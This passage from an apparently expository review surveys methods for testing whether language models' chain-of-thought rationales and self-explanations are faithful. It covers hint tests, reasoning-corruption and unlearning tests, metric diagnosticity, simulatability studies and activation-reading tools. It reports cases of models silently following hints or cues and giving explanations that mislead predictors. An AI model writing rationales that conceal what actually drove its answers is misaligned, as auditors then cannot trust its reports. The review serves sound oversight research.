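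*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) uses a typical version of the test. The researchers first ask a multiple-choice question without a hint. They then randomly choose an answer the model didn't give and add a line such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B." If the model switches to B, they check whether its rationale mentions the professor. Since the model had preferred another answer and the hint pointed to B by chance, the switch is good evidence that the model was influenced by the hint and that the written reasons would not have led to B without it.

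The results also determine how much an auditor can learn when a rationale doesn't mention a hint. Suppose a model mentions a hint 20% of the time when it uses it, and never when it doesn't. The probability of no mention is then 0.8 if the model used the hint and 1 if it didn't, so the omission provides only 0.32 bits of evidence that the model didn't use the hint.

How much can be inferred from a rationale's silence about a piece of information depends on how that information reaches the model. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) built an evaluation, FACE-Eval, to test 15 models with cues about a user's preferences, such as her politics. They placed the same text either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, as when an AI agent looks up her emails. Some cues stated the preference, while others left the model to infer it from raw material. They then checked whether the rationale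 recorded a decision to tailor the answer to the preference, a stricter test than whether it mentioned the cue.

Every model recorded the decision more often when the cue was in the user's message than when it was in a tool result, and more often when the cue was explicit. The gap between messages and tool results ranged from 8 percentage points for one model to 77 for another. But across all the models, the share of answers that followed the cue stayed between 43% and 58% in every condition. A model with a 77-point gap might record the decision 80% of the time for messages and 3% for tool results. A rationale that didn't record the decision would then provide 2.3 bits of evidence against the influence of a message, but only 0.04 bits against the influence of an email the model had looked up. The exact rates depend on which language model judges the rationales. A second judge found higher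 rates for every model but reproduced the main findings.

### Cutting short and corrupting the reasoning

Hint tests leave open whether the rest of the rationale did any work. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, altered rationales and watched whether the answers changed. Each of their four tests aims to exclude one way in which a rationale can be unfaithful:

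| Test | Change to the rationale | Account the test can exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Early answering | Cut it off after each sentence | The model had settled on its answer before it reasoned |
| Adding mistakes | Insert an error and let the model continue | The model ignores what it has written |
| Filler tokens | Replace it with dots | Writing helps only by giving the model more computation |
| Paraphrasing | Reword the beginning and let the model continue | The exact wording carries a hidden code |

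In one algebra problem, 30% of people own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The model multiplied the two figures and chose 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in its reasoning, it calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%, so it was clearly using the written reasoning.

The model's dependence on its reasoning varied widely across eight multiple-choice tasks. The full rationale changed its answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions. Replacing the reasoning with dots did not improve accuracy over having no reasoning, so extra computation did not explain why reasoning helped. Rewording the reasoning made little difference, so the benefit did not come from information hidden in the exact wording either. Larger models produced less faithful reasoning than smaller ones on most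 of the tasks.

An answer that stays the same after these changes is hard to interpret, because the reasoning may have played no part in producing it or may have been one of two routes to it, either of which was enough. For example, a model that remembers that 7 × 8 = 56 can also work it out correctly, and cutting off the working won't change its answer. Similarly, the applicant with the missed payment and the large debt would still have been refused if only one of those problems were removed.

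A changed answer is also limited evidence of faithfulness, because it shows only that the text influenced the answer. Suppose a model favours B from the start, writes a one-sided argument for B, and then relies on that argument when it answers. Deleting the argument would change the answer, even though the argument omits the model's real reason for favouring B. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning can be unfaithful without being post hoc.

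### Unlearning a reasoning step

Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, change the model's weights instead of its text. They take one step of a rationale, such as "metal conducts heat well" in an argument that a metal spoon will get hot, and train the model to forget that step while trying to preserve everything else. They then ask the question again without letting the model reason in writing, and count the step as faithful if the answer changes. They tested four models on four sets of multiple-choice questions, and forgetting key steps frequently changed the answer. The steps that mattered in this test often weren't the ones people found plausible.

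This method can rule out the account in which the answer never depended on the knowledge in the step. But, as Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, it tests only knowledge that the rationale states. If the bank's model wrote only about debts but also used the postcode, unlearning the sentence about debts could still change the decision, and the rationale would then pass. The method is also hard to apply to mathematics, because forgetting a step that contains "+" or "7" may disrupt every other sum.

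### The dispute over unmentioned hints

Zaman and Srivastava argue that hint tests wrongly classify incomplete rationales as unfaithful. A short text must omit much of what a network computes, so a missing hint doesn't prove that the reasons given are false. In their own hint tests on three small models, at least 80% of the rationales for switched answers did not mention the hint. They then tested these rationales in other ways. Replacing the rationale with dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% in one. For one model, Llama 3.2 3B, unlearning a single step changed the answer in at least half of the cases where the test could be used.

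Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many rationales for each question to see whether any would mention the hint. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 rationales mentioned it was close to 0.9 for Gemma 3 4B and below 0.5 for the other two models. With subtler hints, such as a black square beside the suggested answer, taking more samples hardly raised this chance. They interpret a rise with more samples as a sign of incompleteness, since a truly unfaithful model would never mention the hint.

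This argument is weak. If each rationale has an independent 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 is 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or 89%. The curve will rise for any model that occasionally mentions the hint, whatever its reason for otherwise omitting it, and will stay nearly flat if mentions are very rare. Someone who reads a single rationale still has only a 13% chance of learning about the hint.

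A better argument comes from separating two paths by which the hint could affect the answer. Let p(x, c) be the probability of the hinted answer when the model reads question x and rationale c, and let x_h and c_h be the versions with the hint. Then

direct effect = p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

To measure the indirect effect, the model reads the original question, without the hint, and the rationale it wrote with the hint present. Suppose the probability of B is 0.10 with the original question and original rationale. If adding only the hint raises it to 0.35, the direct effect is 0.25. If swapping only the rationale raises it to 0.45, the indirect effect is 0.35. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was significantly above zero for all three small models on all three datasets, even though the rationales never mentioned the professor.

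The result rules out the possibility that these rationales had no effect, but the hint may still have decided the conclusion, with the model writing whatever would support it. A one-sided case for B would make B more likely even if every reason in it was an excuse.

Much of the disagreement arises from the choice of contrast class. The model would have answered A without the hint, so the hint explains why it chose B rather than A, and a rationale that omits the hint doesn't explain that difference. The same rationale may correctly explain why the model chose B rather than C. Zaman and Srivastava are right that an omission doesn't make the rest of a rationale untrue, but the omission is what matters to an auditor looking for hidden influences.

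The judge model in their hint tests was also poor at recognising when a rationale mentioned the hint. It agreed with human annotators 80% of the time, but only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. If these figures describe the same sample, about 16% of the rationales mentioned the hint, so a judge that always answered "no mention" would have agreed with the annotators 84% of the time. The researchers therefore repeated the dot and unlearning tests using only rationales that contained no words from the hint, and their conclusions held.

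Another reply is that hints are too easy to use. A model can copy a professor's answer without writing anything down, but it may not be able to solve a long calculation that way. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) cites Emmons and colleagues (2025) and Sydney Von Arx of the AI evaluation organisation METR (2025) for the view that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform well. If this view is right, a model that conceals its use of a hint may still be unable to conceal a complicated plan.

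### Testing the tests

Since the tests can disagree about the same rationale, someone has to find out which of them work. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, faced this problem with attributions. For the film review "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well", one metric ranked a particular attribution as the most faithful of four, and another ranked it last. They proposed judging a metric F by its diagnosticity, the probability that it ranks a faithful explanation u above an unfaithful one v:

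D(F) = P(F ranks u above v | u is more faithful than v)

To estimate this, one needs pairs in which u really is more faithful than v. Chan and colleagues used attributions from established methods for u and random scores for v. The best metrics measured how much the model's confidence changed after removing the important words or keeping only those words. The worst recorded only whether the model's decision changed. But random scores are easy to beat, like the random texts in tests of feature labels. Random words would be useless as a comparison for rationales, because anyone can see that they explain nothing.

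In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025), Zaman and Srivastava build harder pairs of explanations by giving two copies of a model different false information. One copy is told that Rihanna is a researcher, and the other that she is a lawyer. Asked whether Rihanna is a singer, both copies should answer no, but for different reasons. The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher" is faithful to the first copy but not to the second, so a good metric should score it above "Rihanna is a lawyer" when testing the first copy. Both explanations are readable and fit the answer, so the metric has to detect how the model reached that answer.

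The researchers did this for four tasks and two models, which gave each metric eight diagnosticity scores. Ranking the explanations at random would give a score of 0.5.

| Metric | Lowest | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC-SHAP | 0.32 | 0.94 | 0.56 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Filler tokens | 0.27 | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| Early answering | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
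| Simulatability | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Counterfactual edits | 0 | 0 | 0 |

CC-SHAP compares which parts of the input matter for the answer with which parts matter for the rationale. Simulatability measures whether an explanation helps another model predict the answer. In counterfactual edit tests, researchers insert a random word into the question and, if the answer changes, check whether the explanation mentions that word.

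The last two metrics score near zero because their verdicts are so coarse that the two explanations nearly always tie, and the formula counts a tie as a failure. If a tie counted as half a success, both metrics would score close to 0.5, which would make them uninformative rather than misleading. The other metrics had the same problem when they recorded only whether the answer changed. Measuring the change in the answer's probability instead raised the filler-token score on one task from 0.008 to 0.824.

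CC-SHAP's 0.94 is also doubtful because it comes from a task on analogies between capital cities, where the editing seems to have failed. After the edits, the models assigned a lower probability to the supposedly faithful explanation than to the unfaithful one in more than half of the pairs. Without this task, CC-SHAP's scores range from 0.49 to 0.60.

Paraphrasing was the most consistent metric, beating chance significantly in five of the eight cases. Still, suppose an auditor knows that exactly one of two rationales is faithful. If a metric with a diagnosticity of 0.55 scores the first as more faithful, the likelihood ratio is 0.55 / 0.45, or about 1.2. That is slightly less than one deciban, which Good considered the smallest noticeable weight of evidence.

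These results are limited because the researchers mostly edited the models by putting the false fact in the prompt, and they wrote the explanations themselves. But other evidence also suggests that the tests are unreliable. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) used rationales already labelled as faithful or unfaithful. For the model Qwen3, early answering classified 72% correctly on one set but only 54% and 51% on two others, where guessing would get 50%. A language model that read the rationales scored between 44% and 67%. Wang and colleagues' own detector, which uses the model's activations, averaged 75% over five sets, though it had the advantage of training on labelled examples.

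A metric can also reliably separate two models but rank them in the wrong order. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) introduces several metrics and tests them on two models, using an external criterion to predict how the models should rank. All the metrics differed significantly between the models, but one reversed the predicted order.

### Whether gains on one test carry over to others

If the metrics all measured one property, training a model to do better on one should improve its scores on the rest. Sun and colleagues tested this with a method called FaithMATE. They sampled several rationales for each question, scored them with one metric, and trained the model to prefer the highest-scoring rationale to the lowest. In a second version, the model only imitated the highest-scoring one. They then scored the trained model with all six metrics. The experiment covered three models and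 two sets of questions.

Training a model on one of Lanham and colleagues' four tests improved its score on another in 45 of 72 cases on one set of questions and 51 of 72 on the other. Chance would give about 36, so the tests have something in common, but not much. Training on the added-mistakes test lowered the paraphrasing score in 8 of 12 cases. This makes sense because a model scores well on paraphrasing by keeping its answer when the text changes, and on the other three tests by changing it. A model that reacted to any alteration would do well on those three and badly on paraphrasing.

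Gains on the unlearning test carried over to other metrics more consistently. Training for the test improved scores on the other metrics in 24 of 30 cases on one set of questions and 23 of 25 on the other, so Sun and colleagues recommend it as a training target. Training for the other metrics improved unlearning scores slightly less often, in 40 of 48 cases, and the average gains were small, at most 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1.

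Combining two trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B had a larger effect, raising the early-answering score from 0.12 to 0.38 and the filler-token score from 0.15 to 0.38. But the paraphrasing score, which should be zero, moved from −0.022 to −0.040.

Higher scores may not mean more faithful rationales. In one example, a model had to choose the best way to improve health. Before training, it correctly chose a spa trip but wrote that the benefits of a spa were often cosmetic. After training, it wrote that a spa trip implies rest, and that rest promotes health. Sun and colleagues found that most of the gains on Lanham and colleagues' tests came from this kind of closer agreement between reasoning and answer. A rationale that argues more clearly for an answer would influence the answer more, whether or not it gave the model's original reasons. The researchers don't claim that any of the metrics is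 valid, because nobody knows the models' true reasoning.

### Which steps matter

A test of a whole rationale can miss the fact that one sentence did all the work. Du and colleagues measure the importance of each step by how much it changes the probability that the model ends with its original answer:

A(s, a) = P(original answer | s, a) − P(original answer | s)

Here, s is the question and the reasoning so far, and a is the next step. To estimate the probabilities, the researchers had the model finish its reasoning 50 times from each point. In a geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, which did not change the probability of its final answer. Later it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, and that probability rose from about 52% to 94%. A reader would have had little reason to think either sentence was more important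 than the other.

Du and colleagues call a step consequential if it changes the probability by more than 10 percentage points. In the small model they studied most closely, about 2% of steps were consequential. Language models were poor at identifying these steps from the text, so the researchers trained some for the task. Among the 0.5% of steps that these models ranked highest, 55% to 60% were consequential when the final answer was wrong, but only 8% to 16% were when it was right. Even with measurement error, a score of about 72% was achievable when the answer was right. The text of a correct solution therefore seems to contain little usable information about which steps led the model to it.

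A step can have an importance of zero even if the answer logically depends on it. If the model would have worked out the same intermediate result in every continuation, writing it down doesn't raise the probability of the answer.

The researchers also applied this measure to a hint test, in which a small reasoning model read 100 accounts of personal conflicts and judged whether the writer was in the wrong. Without a hint, 58% of the rationales contained at least one consequential step. With a hint that the writer was not in the wrong, only 15% did. In most of the rationales written with the hint, no step made much difference to the verdict, including any step that mentioned the hint, so a model can acknowledge a hint in a rationale that has little effect on its answer.

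The reasoning also matters more to the answer on harder tasks. Jia and Mu took rationales that led to correct answers, inserted an error into one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue from there. For Gemma 2 9B, the error led to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time on school mathematics, 22.3% on general knowledge and 40.9% on hard reasoning problems. The model's normal accuracy on these tasks was 86.5%, 74.8% and 57.9% respectively.

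The type of inserted error also varied, however. In mathematics the researchers changed numbers or operations, and in other tasks they added misleading statements. To separate the effect of error type from that of difficulty, they tested misleading statements in school mathematics and changed numbers in harder arithmetic. The misleading statements led to wrong answers 6.5% of the time, and the changed numbers did so 64.5% of the time. The researchers attribute 98.8% of the variation they could explain to difficulty and only 0.8% to error type. This probably understates the effect of error type, because misleading statements in the same kind of harder arithmetic had led to wrong answers at most about 24% of the time.

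A model may also answer a hard problem incorrectly without any inserted error. But Jia and Mu found that words from the inserted error reappeared more often in continuations that ended in wrong answers, which suggests that the error contributed to those answers. A model trained specifically to reason was less likely to carry errors through to its answer.

Despite these problems, the main pattern agrees with Lanham and colleagues' finding that reasoning mattered most on algebra and least on easy science questions. It also supports the view that hint tests underestimate how much an auditor can learn from a model's reasoning on hard tasks. But a task that is hard for one model may be easy for a better one. When Du and colleagues switched on extended reasoning in their small model, the share of responses in which the correct answer was likely from the first step onwards rose from 24% to 61%.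 In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

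## Whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model

Suppose the bank's model writes, "Either the missed payment or the debt would have been enough for a refusal." An auditor can test this sentence without looking inside the model. She shows it to someone, asks them to predict what the model would decide if the applicant paid off the debt, and then runs the model to check the prediction. Anyone who believes the sentence will predict a refusal. If the model had written that a refusal required both problems, the same person would have predicted an approval.

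A model is simulatable to the extent that an observer, either a person or another language model, can predict its outputs. Checking whether an explanation improves those predictions tests its discriminativeness fairly directly, since a vague explanation such as "because of the applicant's finances" gives the observer no reason to change a forecast. Simulation scoring applies the same idea to feature labels.

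### Gains and leaks

An observer can often predict a model's decisions without any explanation. If someone correctly predicts 80% of a model's loan decisions from the applications alone, and still gets 80% right after reading the model's explanations, the explanations haven't improved their accuracy. Researchers therefore collect predictions with and without the explanation, and credit the explanation only with the gain in accuracy.

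Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* that even a gain in an observer's accuracy can be worthless, because an explanation can simply give away the answer. One of their questions was what marathon runners who push themselves too hard might be prone to, with the options "passing out", "death" and "exhaustion". The explanation was "if you are running too hard, you are likely to be exhausted." An observer who reads this will choose "exhaustion" without learning anything about how the model chose.

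Leaks are hard to avoid. The researchers estimated that explanations written by people gave away the answer about 85% of the time on one set of questions and 97% on another. They did not think this made the explanations bad, but they wanted to measure what else the explanations contributed. So they checked whether the predictor could name the answer from the explanation alone, without seeing the question. They sorted the explanations into those that leaked and those that did not, found the average gain in each group, and gave the two groups equal weight:

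LAS = ½ (gain in the leaking group + gain in the non-leaking group)

Leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) averages the change in a predictor's accuracy across explanations that leak and those that don't, giving the two groups equal weight. Suppose 900 explanations out of 1,000 leak, and they raise the predictor's accuracy from 80% to 100%. The other 100 lower it from 70% to 60%. The overall gain is 17 percentage points, but the LAS is (20 − 10) / 2, or 5 points.

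Adjusting for leakage made a large difference. On multiple-choice questions about common sense, the predictor reached 92.3% accuracy with one model's explanations and 90.1% with explanations written by people. But the LAS was 14.7 points for the people's explanations and −1.3 for the model's, which is indistinguishable from zero. Crowd workers were most likely to give high ratings to explanations that leaked the answer, and their ratings had little to do with an explanation's effect on simulatability.

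The formula only partly solves the problem. In the leaking group, it still compares predictions made with and without the explanation, so some of that group's gain may come from the leak. If 97% of explanations leak, the remaining 3% determine half of the score, which makes the score less precise.

### Predicting the answer to a changed question

Another way to deal with leaks is to show the predictor a question, the model's answer and its explanation, then ask how the model would answer a related question. An explanation no longer helps by giving away the first answer, because the predictor already has it. Researchers in explainable AI had used such tests before, and *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), by Yanda Chen and colleagues, adapted them to language models under the name counterfactual simulatability.

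That study measured accuracy only with explanations, so it could not show how much they added. It also had language models write the related questions, and some of these tested something other than the explanation. In one case, a model reasoned that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because a hummingbird weighs two grams and a pea weighs one. The related question was whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. To predict the model's answer, an observer has to know what weight the model would give for a dollar bill, which the explanation doesn't mention.

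### Eighteen models and 7,000 pairs

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) restored the comparison with a forecast made without the explanation, and took its changed questions from real data. Its seven datasets cover heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, income, bank marketing, employees who leave their jobs, and moral dilemmas for self-driving cars. In a typical question, a model reads a short description of a patient and decides whether the patient has heart disease. Except in the moral dilemmas, the changed question describes another case from the same dataset that differs in at most two features, such as age and blood pressure.

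The study covered 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which were current in late 2025. It used 7,000 pairs of questions and averaged the results over five predictors, all of them language models. Because a predictor that is usually right has little room to improve, the researchers divided the gain by the largest gain possible:

NSG = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

Here A₀ is the predictor's accuracy without the explanations, A₁ is its accuracy with them, and NSG stands for normalised simulatability gain. If accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.79, the NSG is 0.09 / 0.30, or 0.30, so the explanations have removed 30% of the predictor's errors. An NSG of 1 means perfect prediction, and a negative NSG means the explanations made prediction worse.

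Explanations helped observers predict all 18 models. Prediction accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, a normalised gain of 11% to 37%. The smallest model, Qwen 3 0.6B, had the lowest normalised gain, but above a modest size there was no clear trend. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, had the highest, ahead of GPT-5.2 at 35% and Claude Opus 4.5 at 28%.

No explanation could have raised the NSG score to 100%, because models sometimes give different answers to the same question. For Qwen 3 32B, a predictor that always knew the model's most likely answer would have reached 78%. The model's explanations reached 36%, so most of the shortfall from 100% was not due to randomness.

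These gains may overstate how much the predictors learned from the reasons given. Without explanations, the predictors expected a different answer too often. When a model kept its answer, the predictor gpt-oss-20b wrongly forecast a change 35% of the time without the explanation and 18% with it. Mayne and colleagues count this as explanations correcting a bias. But any text that made the predictor expect the same answer more often would have a similar effect, whatever reasons it gave. If the models kept their answers in 63% of the pairs, the drop in these errors would account for gpt-oss-20b's entire gain of 10.9 points. Comparing the results with a rule that always forecasts "no change" would help show how much the reasons mattered.

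### Explanations that misled every predictor

In one pair of moral dilemmas, a self-driving car's brakes fail. In the first, the car will kill four men if it continues straight and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that since the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. The researchers then swapped the men and the women. By the stated principle, the car should still have continued, but GPT-5.2 chose to swerve, which again killed the men. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same on this pair.

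The stated principle and a preference for sparing women fit the model's answer to the first question equally well. The swap discriminates between them, because the principle implies that the car continues and the preference implies that it swerves. A reader who trusted the explanation would have predicted the wrong answer. But each model answered each question only once, so a single pair like this can't rule out a random choice.

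Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors make the wrong forecast after reading it. Between 5% and 15% of explanations met this definition, depending on the model, and the rate was around 7% for the most capable models. The term is a little strong, because the definition doesn't require that the predictors would have been right without the explanation. Some of these cases may just have been hard to predict.

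The researchers also looked for signs that models were concealing their use of sensitive information. In the income task, changing a person's race, sex or age did not make a highly misleading explanation more likely. In the breast cancer task, changing whether the patient had received radiation therapy made one 83% more likely. This suggests that misleading explanations came more from difficulty describing how the models used medical details than from a tendency to hide social bias. But the moral dilemmas had by far the lowest normalised gain, averaging 6%, compared with 43% for diabetes. For Gemma 3 12B, the gain on the dilemmas was −30%, so a reader would have predicted that model better without its explanations.

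### Explanations borrowed from another model

A plausible explanation might help a predictor even if it came from somewhere else. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. These are the normalised gains, averaged over the best three models in each family:

| Model family | Own explanation | Another model's explanation |
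|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

A model's own explanation consistently helped predictors more than one borrowed from another model. Mayne and colleagues take this as a sign that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves, a claim that needs separate tests. But the borrowed explanations provided 88% to 95% of the gain, so most of what the predictors learned was not specific to the model that gave the explanation. They may have learned reasoning that many models share, such as that a low salary makes people more likely to leave their jobs.

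One case shows where the remaining few points can come from. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2 mainly cited the employee's short time at the company, while Claude cited a combination of low salary, junior position, age and education. The two models gave different answers when the employee had been there longer and had more education, so this second question could distinguish the explanations, unlike the first. All five predictors forecast the model's answer correctly when given its own explanation and incorrectly when given the other model's.

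### Finding out why a model did something odd

People want explanations more often when a model does something strange than when it performs a well-defined task, such as predicting heart disease from a list of features. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHIVE, a system for finding and investigating strange behaviour. As Anthropic notes in its summary of the work, usually nobody knows the true cause of a model's behaviour, so an explanation can't be checked against it directly. CHIVE instead checks whether predictions based on the explanation are correct.

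The system gives a model thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, and collects 30 responses to each. A second language model, the investigator, reads the responses and flags behaviour that seems unexpected. It then proposes causes and tests them by editing the prompt, collecting new responses and measuring how often the behaviour still occurs. Finally, a judge model rates how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation.

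In one investigation, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain code containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function picks a random whole number from 0 to max - 1 and then adds min, so with max = 10 and min = 2 it returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma said that it returns a number from 2 to 9, and made this kind of error in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the parameters to "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, the error occurred in only 1 of 30.

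Gemma still made the error 93% of the time when it saw the function by itself, so the surrounding program wasn't the cause. Adding a comment that stated what the parameters did reduced the rate only to 73%. The rate was 57% with the names "upper" and "lower", and 20% with "range" and "offset". So the error depended on how strongly the names suggested the two ends of a range.

The researchers built the claims only from the measured results of the edits, without assuming that the investigator's explanations were correct. Each claim had the form "this edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points". True claims described edits that had changed the rate by at least 50 points, and false claims described edits that had changed it by at most 15. The false claims were hypotheses the investigator had thought worth testing, so they resemble the near misses that make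 a good test of a feature label.

### Tools that read activations

Karvonen and colleagues used these claims to test three tools that read a model's activations: an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations; a natural-language autoencoder, which writes a description of the activation at a given token; and a sparse autoencoder with labelled features. A predictor received the conversation and a claim, could use one of the tools up to five times, and then estimated the probability that the claim was true.

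The table shows how well the predictor ranked true claims about Gemma 3 27B above false ones, measured by AUC (guessing scores 0.5).

| The predictor could use | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| An activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| A natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| A sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

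None of the tools improved on reading the conversation alone, and two made Gemini's predictions much worse. Allowing more tool uses didn't help, nor did having Claude Fable 5 search overnight for better prompts and settings.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest a reason. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the behaviour and the thing that the edit would change, but almost never connected the two. The natural-language autoencoder explicitly stated that one caused the other for only three of 479 true claims (0.6%). Vaguer clues supporting the claim appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, so such a clue alone has a likelihood ratio of about 1.6, or 0.65 bits. But the predictor already had most of this information from the conversation, and adding the clues to its estimates raised the score by only 0.001.

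A description can be accurate and still point to the wrong cause. A user asked what kinds of goals people set when they stream on Twitch, without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up the goals of the channel "xqc". That name appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of a different tool. At the word "xqc", the natural-language autoencoder often described famous streamers. This was reasonable because xQc is one, but the description fitted both the possibility that Gemma had copied the default and the possibility that it had thought of a celebrity. The predictor concluded that Gemma had thought of a celebrity, and lowered its estimate of the probability that changing the default would affect the behaviour from 0.56 to 0.32. In fact, changing the default eliminated the behaviour.

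The same kinds of tools had done well in earlier tests on models trained to have a hidden quirk, such as keeping a secret word. In those models, the secret stands out because it can appear in the activations without being in the prompt. The cause of an ordinary mistake is harder to pick out because it is usually something in the prompt, and many other things in the prompt are active too.

The result covers only tools that read activations. Karvonen and colleagues excluded methods that change activations, because changing the model's internals comes close to running the experiment whose result the predictor is supposed to forecast. They also don't establish whether activations lack the causal information or the tools fail to extract it.

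Defenders of such tools often say the tools are meant to suggest hypotheses, which other methods can test. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a behaviour. They described each behaviour to Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 and asked for five guesses at the cause. In every case, the published cause was among a model's first three guesses at least 60% of the time. If a language model can guess the right cause this easily, the harder part is finding evidence that favours it over the other guesses.

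### Training models to explain themselves

Karvonen and colleagues also used the investigations to train two models, Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, to explain their own behaviour as the investigator does, by naming causes and the edits that would demonstrate them. Five predictors, from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8, then read the explanations and judged claims about behaviour that the training had not covered.

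Before training, the models' explanations didn't help any of the predictors. After training, they helped the weakest predictors and hurt the strongest. The explanations given after training confidently named specific edits but were often wrong. A weak predictor learns little from a long conversation, so even an unreliable explanation can improve its forecasts. A strong predictor already forecasts well, so trusting a false statement can hurt its forecasts more.

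In a separate test, the models read accounts of personal conflicts along with the user's opinion about who was in the wrong, then gave a verdict and explained it. After training, Qwen3-8B attributed its verdict to the user's opinion 84% of the time when the opinion had changed the verdict, and 82% of the time when it had made almost no difference. The likelihood ratio is 1.02, so this explanation, though specific, was practically useless as evidence that the opinion had changed the verdict. For the larger model the figures were 61% and 31%, a ratio of about 2, or one bit of evidence.

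Teaching the same two models to answer yes or no to claims about their own behaviour worked better. They became about as accurate as Opus 4.8 was when it judged the same claims from the conversation.

Others have trained models on simulatability directly. In 2020, Hase and colleagues rewarded explanations that helped a predictor and penalised leaks, but only one of the four changes in LAS they tested was statistically significant. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), Hase and Potts reward a model for reasoning that lets a predictor forecast its answers to changed inputs. According to Karvonen and colleagues, this improved results by 35 percentage points when the change was a planted hint, but by only 2 points on more general benchmark questions, where the model has to work out which of many possible influences mattered instead of learning to report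 one kind.

### Human predictors

Most of these studies use language models as predictors because they are cheap. Hong and Roth (2026) also tested 28 people in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* The participants read a yes-or-no question, such as whether a cheetah could outrun a car, along with GPT-4's answer. They predicted GPT-4's answer to a related question, then predicted it again after reading GPT-4's explanation for the first answer.

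Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, about 15 more correct forecasts out of 700. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The gain in accuracy is small enough to be due to chance and does not justify such a large gain in confidence, though Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people. Some of the added confidence may have come from seeing the questions a second time. Still, an auditor's feeling that she understands a model after reading its explanation is weak evidence that she does.

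The participants' written comments suggest that explanations helped when they stated a criterion that people could apply to the second question. If the second question changed a condition that the explanation hadn't discussed, people had no basis for a prediction. Some explanations led people to replace a correct prediction with a wrong one. One explanation compared mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs, and a participant wrongly inferred that the model would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth describe such explanations as persuasive but not diagnostic.

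Language models gained far more than people did from the same kinds of explanation, on average about 30 percentage points for a weaker predictor and 15 for a stronger one. Part of this gain may come from how the test worked, since a language model could apparently decline to make a forecast. Without explanations, the weaker one scored 40.5% on one type of yes-or-no question, below the 50% expected from random guessing. An explanation could raise its score simply by making it more willing to guess. Where people and a language model judged the same questions, they made the same forecast only about 60% of the time, so a gain for one is weak evidence of a gain for the other.

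### Attributions put into words

Simulation can also compare kinds of explanation that otherwise have little in common. In a second study, Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, turned attributions into sentences and compared them with rationales. Three small open models answered questions about passages from Wikipedia. The predictor, GPT-5-mini, had to forecast a model's answer to another question about the same passage. The table shows how much each kind of explanation raised the share of forecasts that matched the model's answer exactly:

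| Explanation | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The most influential sentence, in a fixed template | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| The most influential sentence and words | 8.1 to 8.9 |
| The most influential word | −1.1 to 0.6 |
| The attribution, reworded by a language model | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| A justification written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| A chain of thought | 18.4 to 24.0 |

Single words were useless, presumably because a word without its context rarely distinguishes one answer from another. The reworded attributions were more fluent than the templates but much less useful.

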